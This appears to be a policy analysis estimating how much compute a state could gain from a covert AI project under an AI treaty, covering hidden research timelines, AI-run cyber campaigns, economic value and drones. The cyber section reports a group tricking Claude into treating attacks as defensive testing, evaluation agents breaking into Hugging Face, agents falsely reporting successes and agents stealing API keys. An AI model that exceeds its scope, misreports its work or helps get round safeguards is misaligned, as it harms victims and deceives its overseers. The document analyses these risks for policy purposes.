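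With these inputs, the team calculates that a covert effort would take more than a decade to reach superintelligence, according to Astral Codex Ten. The team member in the comments gives around a 10 per cent chance that the covert project matches top human experts in every field before 2040 without being detected. One author gives about a 20 per cent chance overall that a covert project overtakes the other parties to the deal, or is on track to and so forces them to respond. Only the second estimate includes projects that are merely on track. The team worries more that the deal will fail, and gives about even odds that it breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years.

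### Ten years for one year's work

A reader of the scenario was baffled that the covert project would need more than ten years to finish about one year of work, particularly when the rest of the world publishes its algorithms. In the scenario's version of an unrestrained race, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, so China is about a year from superintelligence when its covert project begins. In the covert branch, however, China's AI doesn't match top experts until 2043 or reach superintelligence until 2044.

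The authors replied that computing drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. A year of the race means a year with a leading laboratory's chips. To see what this implies, suppose that research speed rises with computing to the power $\alpha$. A project with one thirtieth of the chips then takes

$$T = W \times 30^{\alpha}$$

years to do $W$ years of the laboratory's work. The reader's $W$ is 1. But the authors start the deal a year before the automated coder, and Hamamoto reports their estimate that a race would take about another year from there to an AI capable of taking over, so 2 may be closer.

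| $\alpha$ | One laboratory-year of work | Two laboratory-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 11 years |
| 0.75 | 13 years | 26 years |
| 1 | 30 years | 60 years |

A decade is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, even if research isn't strictly proportional to computing, but it isn't a safe lower limit. The project could finish sooner because the state keeps its human researchers when it loses its chips, which lowers $\alpha$, and because leaked progress reduces the work left to do. If the whole 38 per cent leaked at once, 11 years would become 7. In practice it would leak slowly, because the treaty holds back the research that produces it. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for a project cut to a thirtieth of its computing, so the 10 per cent estimate probably has to rest in large part on the chance of catching the project before it finishes.

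The reader also asked why the covert project should start so far back when expert-level AI had become common technology. The paper's answer relies on keeping the weights secure, but in the table 10 per cent of them leak. A state that stole an expert-level model in 2035 could skip most of the development. At most a year of a leading laboratory's work would remain, which would take the state five years at $\alpha = 0.5$ and finish at about the time the scenario's pause ends. One well-timed theft may be worth more than several years of hidden research to a state that means to break the treaty.

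In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's co-author, Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is probably true until 2035. After that, the open projects stop at the level of top experts, so the covert one can catch up by continuing to advance.

Some critics doubt that compute matters this much. By some estimates the human brain runs on roughly one H100's worth of compute, so a state might find a more brain-like architecture that doesn't need a large fleet of chips. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team replied that there have rarely been sudden leaps to designs that need far less compute than frontier models. They added that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and that Plan A gives no obvious new reason why they would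 succeed. The argument is sensible, but it relies on a historical record that doesn't include large numbers of automated researchers looking for such a design.

Wear on the chips makes a long project harder. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that ran from 2030 to 2043 would have to replace all its chips twice while inspectors were watching every new chip leave the factory.

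A fleet of 100,000 chips is a fifth the size of the one in the covert branch, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ it would take a little more than twice as long. One author thinks a project of this size would give a state little strategic advantage under Plan A, but he worries more about it if governments shut down AI development altogether. In that case, by 2040 the project might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else had made progress. The person he was debating thought espionage would more likely than not expose the project first.

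A state might also cheat without expecting to win. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China gains from a covert project whatever its outcome, because the deal slows America down in the meantime. The reader concluded that the scenario was much more likely than 10 per cent. This confuses the chance that a state tries with the chance that it succeeds, which is what the 10 per cent refers to. But the argument is a good reason not to assume that a low chance of success would deter a state.

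### Signs that inference is the scarce input

The cleanest evidence would come from a laboratory experiment that changed one input at a time. The laboratory could give a team of agents a fixed problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. It could then repeat the work twice, once with ten times as many agents and the same experiment budget, and once with the original number of agents and ten times the budget. If the extra agents produced the bigger gain, inference would be the main limit on progress, and the state should use most of its hidden chips to run copies of the model. The laboratory would need to run the test at several model sizes, because adding agents could easily produce large gains on small models and none near the frontier.

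Laboratories could also check their queues to see what limits their research. If agents spend most of their time waiting for training runs, the limit is experiments, and if experiment chips sit idle because there are too few good ideas to test, the limit is inference or research taste. A laboratory short of inference would presumably move chips from experiments to agents, so even outsiders could learn something from changes in how it divides its chips, although a company might also move chips to serve customers.

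Public benchmarks are a weaker test. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, yet Epoch AI's data showed no acceleration in capability growth by August 2026. This is mild evidence for the bottleneck. But models take months to develop, so the work Claude led over the summer would barely show up in that data. If capability growth stays on its old trend through 2027 while agents take over most of the research, it will be hard to argue that a state with a covert model is limited mainly by how many copies it can run.

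## Estimating the compute for a state's cyber campaigns

In a cyber campaign, a state can find a flaw in widely used software once and reuse it against many victims, but it has to work its way through each victim's network separately. Neither task seems to need many chips. With a few thousand hidden H100-equivalents, the state could probably attack 10,000 poorly defended organisations in a month. It would be more likely to run short of trusted staff or lose its secrecy than to run out of compute.

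For the part that grows, the share of the fleet that a campaign takes up is

$$s = \frac{N \times A \times T}{C \times D}$$

where $N$ is the number of targets, $A$ the attempts per target, $T$ the tokens per attempt, $C$ the tokens the fleet produces in a day and $D$ the number of days. If $s$ is above 1, the fleet is too small. An H100-equivalent writes 86 million tokens a day in the main case of 20 copies per chip, and a tenth of that in the low case. The hard terms to estimate are $A$ and $T$.

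### What one break-in takes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures both on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps, ending in control of the whole network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

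Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so $A$ could be as low as 1.5 or as high as 15. The difference between the two versions could also be due to chance, although the newer one finished a second range that the older one had failed to finish.

A model's success depends heavily on its token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, and that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million. On AISI's shorter tasks, each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million.

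In that example, many short attempts use fewer tokens than a few long ones, because a success takes 40 million tokens on average at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger. But repeating short attempts only helps if the failures are due to chance. An average success rate of 5 per cent could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case repeating the attempts would achieve nothing.

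AISI also finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. The figure for a week looks high for network attacks. A billion tokens for a 40-hour week is 25 million per hour of human work, yet about 30 million were enough for a range that takes a person 20 hours.

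Newer models fail much less often. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger protections and no planted entry point. AISI had expected that no model released that year would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). For a model this capable on a network like this one, $A$ is 1.

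Real networks would often be harder to attack than these ranges. The attacker in The Last Ones already has access to the network, and a setup error in Zero Energy put the models further inside than AISI intended. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but no security team was watching, and neither range penalised a model for setting off alarms. In another set of ranges, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents missed ways in, varied a lot from run to run and left signs that could alert defenders.

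The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets and better software around the model could improve them. The results are a minimum for what the models can do, but getting past a defended network could still take far more tokens than the test did.

### Ten thousand targets in thirty days

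Suppose a state wants to attack 10,000 organisations in 30 days. The low budget is one attempt at 30 million tokens, the smallest amount that was enough for The Last Ones. The middle budget is 100 million tokens per attempt and 3.3 attempts per success, which is what Mythos Preview needed in April.

The high budget is based on a real campaign. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported on a group it links to China and calls Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX, free software that lets language models carry out intrusions under a person's direction. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The high budget combines this token count with the same 3.3 attempts.

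| Budget | Tokens per target | Tokens for 10,000 targets | Chips needed, main case | Chips needed, low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 million | 300 billion | 120 | 1,200 |
| Middle | 330 million | 3.3 trillion | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| High | 4.7 billion | 47 trillion | 18,000 | 180,000 |

The fleet of 1,000 chips can cover the low budget in the main case but falls just short in the low case. The fleet of 10,000 can cover the middle budget in the main case and would need 39 days in the low case. The high budget requires 100,000 chips in the main case, and only the fleet of 500,000 is large enough in the low case.

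These figures are almost certainly too high, because they treat every token as written by the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run averaged 1,300 tokens a second. One copy of the model writes about 50 a second, so unless the run used many copies at once, nearly all its tokens were text that the model read or reread, and reading takes much less compute than writing. The next table estimates the compute for that run in three ways. Ranges run from the main case to the low case.

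| Method | H100-hours per run | Chips for 10,000 runs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Count every token as written | 20–200 | 280–2,800 |
| Convert the price at $2 per H100-hour | 84 | 1,200 |
| Assume one copy, using its share of a chip for 15.4 hours | 0.8–8 | 11–110 |

Price is the least reliable of the three. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token test on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro isn't a small model, so profit margins and discounts for text the system has already processed probably explain much of the gap.

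The same correction shrinks the high budget most, because all 1.4 billion of those tokens were input. If the system had already processed 96 per cent of them, as it had in Call Center Doctors' logs, the model had only 56 million new tokens to read. An H100 could read those in about two and a half hours at the speed LMSYS measured, compared with 390 hours to write 1.4 billion tokens in the main case. Even the 180,000 chips in the table would then fall to fewer than 2,000. The true saving is smaller because LMSYS used short prompts, but a fleet of 10,000 chips is probably enough for this campaign, and 1,000 may be enough.

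Reading the stolen documents could take more compute than stealing them. If each victim yields a billion tokens of documents, reading every victim's documents within the month would take 600 H100s at LMSYS's speed, or 6,000 at a tenth of that speed. A state short of chips could search the documents for a few topics instead.

### What real campaigns have used

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions. Even if each target took 1.4 billion tokens, all counted as output, a fleet of 1,000 could generate enough for the whole campaign in half a day in the main case.

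*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the group had to deceive Claude into treating the work as defensive testing. Anthropic discovered the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's service. A state with its own model can train the safeguards away, and no outside company sees what the model is doing.

Vapor Panda's campaign, less than a year later, was much larger. It targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days from a single ARTEX controller. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike estimated that about 140 were compromised but confirmed further activity inside only nine. If each target had taken 1.4 billion tokens, 300 chips could have generated all the tokens in the main case.

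Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's models, which anyone can use. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes another campaign, in which agents stole other customers' API keys and used them to pay for more inference. So a state can attack poorly defended organisations without a covert model or hidden chips.

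Running a covert model is a good use of chips only against targets that other models can't break into. Zero Energy suggests that such targets exist and that the difference between models can be abrupt, since Sol failed every time and both Astra models succeeded every time. Against such targets, a state is limited by the quality of its model, and running more copies of Sol might have achieved nothing.

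The largest number of agents known to have worked on one attack is also small compared with the four fleets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. Running all 1,200 at once would take between 60 and 600 H100-equivalents.

### Searching for flaws

The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A single zero-day in a popular program can give access to thousands of networks, so the compute needed to find it hardly depends on how many organisations the state plans to attack.

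OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra look for zero-days in a web browser, using up to 64 subagents. The first success took 29 hours, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, although the version it attacked lacked some of the released browser's protections. At two copies per chip, 64 copies would occupy 32 H100s and use about 930 H100-hours over the 29 hours. A fleet of 1,000 H100s could run more than 700 such searches in a month.

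Many of those searches would fail. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had success rates of 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 14 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so nobody knows how much inference a success there would take, or whether more inference would produce one.

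Failed runs matter little if they are cheap and the model occasionally succeeds. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a task that a model solved in only 1.7 per cent of runs, at $3.81 per run or $224 per success. Another task, with a success rate of about 4 per cent, cost $965 per success. The state can also check results cheaply by testing suspected flaws on its own copy of the software.

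### Staff, secrecy and blame

Human direction limits a campaign less than it used to. A CrowdStrike executive told reporters that a hacker at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. At Vapor Panda's pace, attacking 10,000 organisations in 30 days would take about 18 operations of that size at once. Someone would still have to decide which networks were worth pursuing and what to do inside them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026), Check Point, another security company, found that ARTEX agents ran large attacks for a few hundred dollars but also reported successes that hadn't happened. People have to catch those errors or build software to do it.

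A state could leave the agents unsupervised, but it might then first hear of an attack from the victim. OpenAI supervised its agents loosely, and it worked out only on 20 July that they had probably carried out the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

Detection also changes how the state should spend its tokens. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a chance $d$ of alerting the victim, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in before that happens is

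$$P = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

If $d$ is 20 per cent, an attacker that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts gets in only 21 per cent of the time, however many attempts it can make, while one that succeeds in 30 per cent gets in 68 per cent of the time. In AISI's example, short attempts used fewer tokens per success, but long ones are better against a watchful victim. Irregular similarly argues that a failed attempt can have serious consequences for a state, and that the odds of early success may matter more than cost.

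How often victims notice attacks is uncertain, and the public record can't settle the question because it contains only the campaigns that somebody caught. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Later models may be quieter, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the Zero Energy results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

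The more victims a state attacks with one zero-day, the more likely someone is to discover it. If each of 10,000 victims has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering the flaw, and the chances are independent, there is only a 37 per cent chance that none of them does. Once anyone discovers it, the software's maker can fix it for everyone. A state with a valuable flaw therefore has good reason to use it on only a few important targets, which takes very few chips.

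Victims may also struggle to identify their attackers. The European Commission detected an AI-driven attack on 22 October 2026, and four weeks later its spokesman still declined to say who was behind it, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The tool used in the attack, ARTEX, was little help in identifying the attacker because several groups were using it by then. But attribution can be fast. CrowdStrike published its report on Vapor Panda 12 days after that campaign began.

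A state that is breaking a treaty has more to lose from attribution than an ordinary attacker. If the treaty limited permitted models to Sol's level and someone then broke into networks as well protected as Zero Energy, other governments would suspect a covert model, although they would first have to rule out a very good human team. The state could avoid suspicion by attempting only what a permitted model could do, but then it would gain little from having a covert one.

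### The defenders' larger fleets

Defenders have far more compute. If they used 1 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents to search for flaws, they would have 20 times as many as a hidden fleet of 10,000. They can also study their own source code and don't need to hide, and finding a flaw once protects everyone who installs the fix. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes Drew Breunig's argument that to harden a system, defenders must use more tokens to find flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. On that view, defenders should beat a small hidden fleet.

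However, when AISI raised the budget per task 20-fold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose only about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. By Ord's rule of thumb, defenders who use 100 times as much inference compute can match a covert model trained with about 25 times as much compute as theirs. If the covert model is further ahead than that, it could find flaws that the defenders miss, and Sol's failures suggest that extra inference may not always make up for even a smaller gap.

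AI can also defend a network during an attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) had language models attack and defend simulated networks. With nobody defending, the attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 per cent of cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military intelligence network, the attackers held none of its 15 machines at the end. On a company network, it did not stop the attackers, but it tripled the time they needed and cut the number of machines they took by 45 per cent. These tests don't show how a permitted model would do against a much better covert one. SecurityBrief reports that the security company Simbian found in its own benchmark that frontier models still fall well short of defending on their own.

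Monitoring networks takes more compute than attacking them, because defenders must cover every network all the time, while an attacker needs chips only for the networks it chooses. If ten million organisations each ran one copy of an AI model continuously, they would need between 500,000 and 5 million H100-equivalents, or up to a quarter of the world's stock. The defenders' advantage is therefore greatest in shared software, where they can fix a flaw for everyone at once, and smaller in each organisation's own network.

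Even in shared software, finding a flaw first helps only if organisations install the fix. Haigh advised British organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch, but many organisations don't. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that attackers with AI tools entered Canadian government networks in November 2026, and that officials said many of the flaws and techniques involved were already well known. Using more chips to find flaws would not have fixed the ones already known.

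## Testing whether a hidden fleet could lift a national economy

A hidden fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably add less than 0.1 per cent to China's output, and about 0.7 per cent even if every copy of the model did a worker's whole job. Two reasonable ways to value the fleet's work are to estimate what the chips would earn if the state rented them out and to count each copy as a worker, and the results differ by a factor of about 80. China is the natural test case because few other states could hide so many chips. It produces roughly $20 trillion of goods and services a year with about 730 million workers.

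### What the chips would earn

Over a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is worth $1.75 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of China's output.

Rents have risen since $2 an hour was the usual price. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that the H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August. American list prices are higher still. In October, IntuitionLabs found H100s at $3.99 an hour from the cloud companies Lambda and Runpod, and at $5.97 from Amazon for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance.

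But $2 an hour is still about right for China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* gives the top rate around Shanghai as 15.1 yuan an hour, a little over $2. Its *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* lists a five-year contract, which is closer to what a state would need, at about 14.6 yuan. Even at Amazon's price, a year of the fleet's work would be worth only $5.2 billion.

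### Counting each copy as a worker

At 20 copies per chip, the fleet runs 2 million copies. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year and a person works about 2,000, so the copies can work as many hours as nearly 9 million people, or 1.2 per cent of China's workforce.

Output would rise by less than 1.2 per cent, because the extra workers would have to share the existing machines and buildings. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts the labour elasticity of output in the United States at around 0.6, so 1 per cent more labour produces around 0.6 per cent more output. If China's elasticity is similar, the fleet would add 0.7 per cent to its output, or about $140 billion a year.

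The table repeats both tests for the fleet of 500,000 chips, using today's economy and prices.

| Test | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at $2 an hour | $1.75 billion (0.01%) | $8.8 billion (0.04%) |
| Rent at $5.97 an hour | $5.2 billion (0.03%) | $26 billion (0.13%) |
| Labour, one worker per chip | $7 billion (0.04%) | $36 billion (0.2%) |
| Labour, two copies per chip | $14 billion (0.07%) | $72 billion (0.4%) |
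| Labour, 20 copies per chip | $140 billion (0.7%) | $720 billion (3.6%) |

The table includes a row with one worker per chip because nobody knows how much computing it takes to replace a person completely. Some estimates put the human brain's computing power at about one H100. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) quotes a range equivalent to 10 to 1,000 H100s. At 10 chips per worker, the labour test gives the smaller fleet only $0.7 billion, which is less than its rent.

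### What decides between the two tests

The labour test multiplies five numbers:

$$V = C \times k \times 4.38 \times \theta \times w$$

$C$ is the number of chips, $k$ is the number of copies per chip, and 4.38 is the number of work-years a copy can do in a year. $\theta$ is the share of a worker's job that a copy does, and $w$ is what one more worker adds to output, about $16,000 a year in China on these figures. The table assumes $\theta$ is 1. The labour test would give the same answer as rent at $2 an hour if $\theta$ were about 1.2 per cent in the main case, or 12 per cent with two copies per chip.

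Chip rents suggest that $\theta$ is much closer to those figures than to 1 for the models now on sale. If a copy could do a whole job, one chip would replace 88 workers and produce $1.4 million a year. Firms would then bid rents far above $2 an hour.

Restrepo models this argument with an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Once chips are plentiful, a person's wage settles at the value of the computing needed to replace them. At 20 copies per chip, a work-year takes 100 chip-hours, so either the wage falls towards $200 or chip rent rises towards $160 an hour. The two tests then agree. The large gap between their results today is good evidence that people still do most of what makes a job valuable.

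A covert model might be much better than the ones on sale, though, and market prices can't reflect the value of a model that buyers don't know exists. Restrepo's analysis also implies that the first chips are worth the most, because an efficient economy uses scarce computing where it saves the most labour.

The Bun rewrite is one such use. It took about 8,400 H100-hours, at two copies per chip, to do an estimated three engineer-years of work. If an engineer in China costs $50,000 a year, each chip produced about $18 of work an hour, nine times its rent. At that rate the fleet of 100,000 would produce nearly $16 billion a year, but the state would have to find more than 100,000 jobs of that size every year, each with good automatic tests. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5, the model that did the work, so the state would gain nothing from secrecy.

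Chip rents give some evidence of how much a better model adds to the value of a chip. H100 rents rose by between a third and a half in the first nine months of 2026, while models improved a great deal. A covert model a year ahead of its rivals might therefore raise the value of the fleet's work from $1.75 billion to perhaps $2.6 billion. This estimate is rough, because the supply of chips was also growing and competition between developers passes much of the benefit to customers. A state that was the only owner of a model could keep more of that benefit.

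### Broad automation and the work that stays slow

In the Epoch AI article, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett say they think most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy. Research contributes less to growth than people assume. Labour productivity has grown by 1.9 per cent a year since 1988, and they estimate that American research and development, public and private, accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of that. Research jobs are also harder to automate than they look. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that a medical scientist does need only abstract reasoning.

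If they are right, a state needs an enormous number of copies to get most of the benefit, which supports RAND's view that a good model is worth little without a large fleet. But they compare totals, and a state with few chips should care about the return on each copy. By their figures, research has about a fifth of the effect of labour overall, and the country spends a twentieth as much on research labour as on labour overall. A copy that could fully replace a researcher might therefore be worth around four times as much as one doing average work.

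Other economists doubt that even very large numbers of copies would transform output quickly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to be done, so that the slow ones hold back the rest. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $s$ of the economy's costs, output would grow by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

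where $\sigma$ measures how easily the economy can replace one task with more of another. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited free labour for half of all paid work, roughly everything that people could do remotely on a computer, would raise it by 18 per cent.

The second result depends heavily on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were 0.75, output would more than triple. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call heroic, so their forecasts of long-run growth are less reliable.

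These limits would hardly affect 9 million extra workers spread across China's whole economy, but they matter if the state can use the copies in only a few parts of it. The fleet of 500,000 could work as many hours as 44 million people, which might add 3.6 per cent to output if the copies worked across the whole economy. If software is also about 2 per cent of China's economy and all the copies worked in software, the gain could not exceed 0.9 per cent.

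Much of the remaining work is physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes Restrepo's model so that computers can never do some essential physical tasks, and finds that workers then keep a lasting share of national income. A language model could plan a building site or a factory's deliveries, but the state would still need people to lay bricks and drive lorries.

Checking the copies' work could be just as serious a limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth depends more on the cost of human verification than on the cost of automation, and that firms using large amounts of unchecked AI work would do hidden damage to the economy. If one person can supervise 50 copies at a time, 2 million copies working around the clock would need 175,000 full-time supervisors.

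*Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), adds that many tasks would cost far more to do with AI than with people. It cites an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades in many cases, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Falling prices have weakened this argument for programming, but it still applies to jobs that need a custom system for each workplace.

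### What developers had to ration

Developers with excellent models have repeatedly run out of chips to serve their users. In February 2025, soon after the success of R1, DeepSeek stopped selling API credit for nearly three weeks. OpenAI limited image generation the following month because demand was overloading its chips. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude, partly because a few subscribers were running it around the clock.

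The shortage continued in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster that spring to buying drugs. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* reported that in September, a leading Chinese AI application made free users who reached their limit wait a week and hadn't opened new subscriptions. Another buyer offered 100,000 yuan a month per server, above the top market rate of 87,000, but couldn't find any.

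Chinese developers blame American export controls for much of their shortage of computing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that DeepSeek said limited access to chips was holding it back, and IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that chip bans, not money, were the problem. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that leading Chinese laboratories name scarce computing power as a main constraint. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls, but its account here matches what they say.

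A state could not supply a national market from a hidden fleet of 100,000 H100s, because three companies alone have wanted far more chips than that for their own products. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had 1.3 million H20 chips on order. IFP says an H20 runs models 20 per cent faster than an H100, which would make the order equal to more than 1.5 million H100s for inference, 15 times the hidden fleet.

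But high demand doesn't prove that the rationed work was valuable. Developers mostly turned away free users, people making pictures, and the heaviest users on flat-rate plans, who paid little or nothing for each extra answer. Rental prices are better evidence because they show what buyers will pay. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the price of renting an H200 rose by 160 per cent between January and October 2026, compared with 35 per cent for the H100. The H200's advantage is its memory, so buyers seem to be paying specifically for inference.

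### Why wide use would give the model away

Erdil and Barnett expect the effects of broad automation to be "diffuse and salient", meaning they would reach most industries and most people would notice them. Such visible effects would make it harder for a state to hide its model.

The biggest risk is the number of people involved. If each of the 175,000 supervisors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the secret in a given year, the chance that none of them does is only 17 per cent. The state could reduce the risk by telling users that the model was an upgraded version of a permitted one. However, users in thousands of firms would include foreign employees, academics and competitors, any of whom could give the model a standard test and find that it scored far too well.

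Network traffic would be easier to hide than the fleet's size suggests. At 4 bytes per token, the 8.6 trillion tokens the fleet writes each day come to about 3 gigabits a second. Even if each token written needs 36 new tokens of input, as in Call Center Doctors' logs, the total is about 120 gigabits a second, which a few optical fibres can carry. Inspectors would learn more from the traffic's destination than from its volume. Thousands of firms sending data to an undeclared building would look suspicious, so the state would probably have to route the traffic through a declared data centre.

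National statistics probably wouldn't reveal the smaller fleet, since outside estimates of China's growth in a single year differ from the official figure by more than 0.7 percentage points. Gains in one industry would be easier to see. If software firms doubled their output without hiring, or laid off half their programmers, investors and journalists would want to know how.

If permitted models can do the work, the state could also declare its hidden chips (about 5 per cent of China's stock) and get most of the same benefit by using them openly, with no risk of being caught. Ordinary economic growth is therefore a poor reason to cheat on the agreement unless the covert model can do valuable work that permitted models can't do at all.

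### Narrow use in finance or a few state firms

Secrecy is much easier in finance, where profits depend far more on how much money a fund invests than on how many copies of the model it runs. If a state fund with $200 billion earned one extra percentage point a year, it would gain $2 billion, which is more than the rental value of the entire fleet. It might need only a few hundred chips to do this. Funds normally keep their methods secret, and only a small team would need access to the model.

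Outsiders would find such an advantage hard to detect. If the fund's annual returns usually differ from the market's by 3 percentage points, outsiders would need about 36 years of returns to be reasonably sure that beating the market by one point a year wasn't luck. The state could find out sooner because it sees every trade.

But the state may not get that extra point. Permitted models already forecast about as well as the best people, and other investors use them too. The fund's own trades would also move prices against it, and a larger fund would move them more. Trading profits mostly come from other investors, so the country as a whole gains only if the losers are foreign. An extra $2 billion could matter a great deal to a small state under sanctions, but it is 0.01 per cent of China's output.

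State firms offer a better chance of real growth if the model can fix a problem that holds back many other firms. Chip-making is the obvious candidate in China. Rhodium Group cites a report from early 2025 that the chipmaker SMIC had raised its yield of working AI chips for Huawei from 20 to 40 per cent in a year. If a covert model helped its engineers reach 60 per cent, the factory would produce 50 per cent more working chips from the same materials. Only a few hundred people would need to use the model, and the firm could say the improvement came from practice.

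Extra processors might sit unused for lack of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei's AI chips also need and which China had been importing and stockpiling. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would watch chip factories more closely than almost any other business. They would watch a power company or a shipping line less closely, but better planning there would probably save a few per cent of costs at most.

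A state might gain more, relative to its rivals, from attacking their economies than from improving its own. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that the weak links that slow AI's benefits can also speed up its harms, because damage to one essential link affects everything that depends on it. The state needs millions of copies in many industries to raise output noticeably, but a few copies might be enough to disable a payment system.

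## Military AI on drones and other devices outside data centres

A state could put AI on hundreds of thousands of drones without using any hidden chips to run it, because the models run on small computers inside the weapons (edge inference). Russia and Ukraine already do this with modules that cost a few hundred dollars. A covert model could help build better drone models in about a week on 100 H100s. The covert model would probably add little, because a model small enough for a drone keeps only a narrow part of a large model's ability, and fairly simple software already provides much of the military gain.

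The computing has to happen on board because the enemy jams radio links. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, jamming means that a drone in combat can't rely on a remote server. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

### What the small models do

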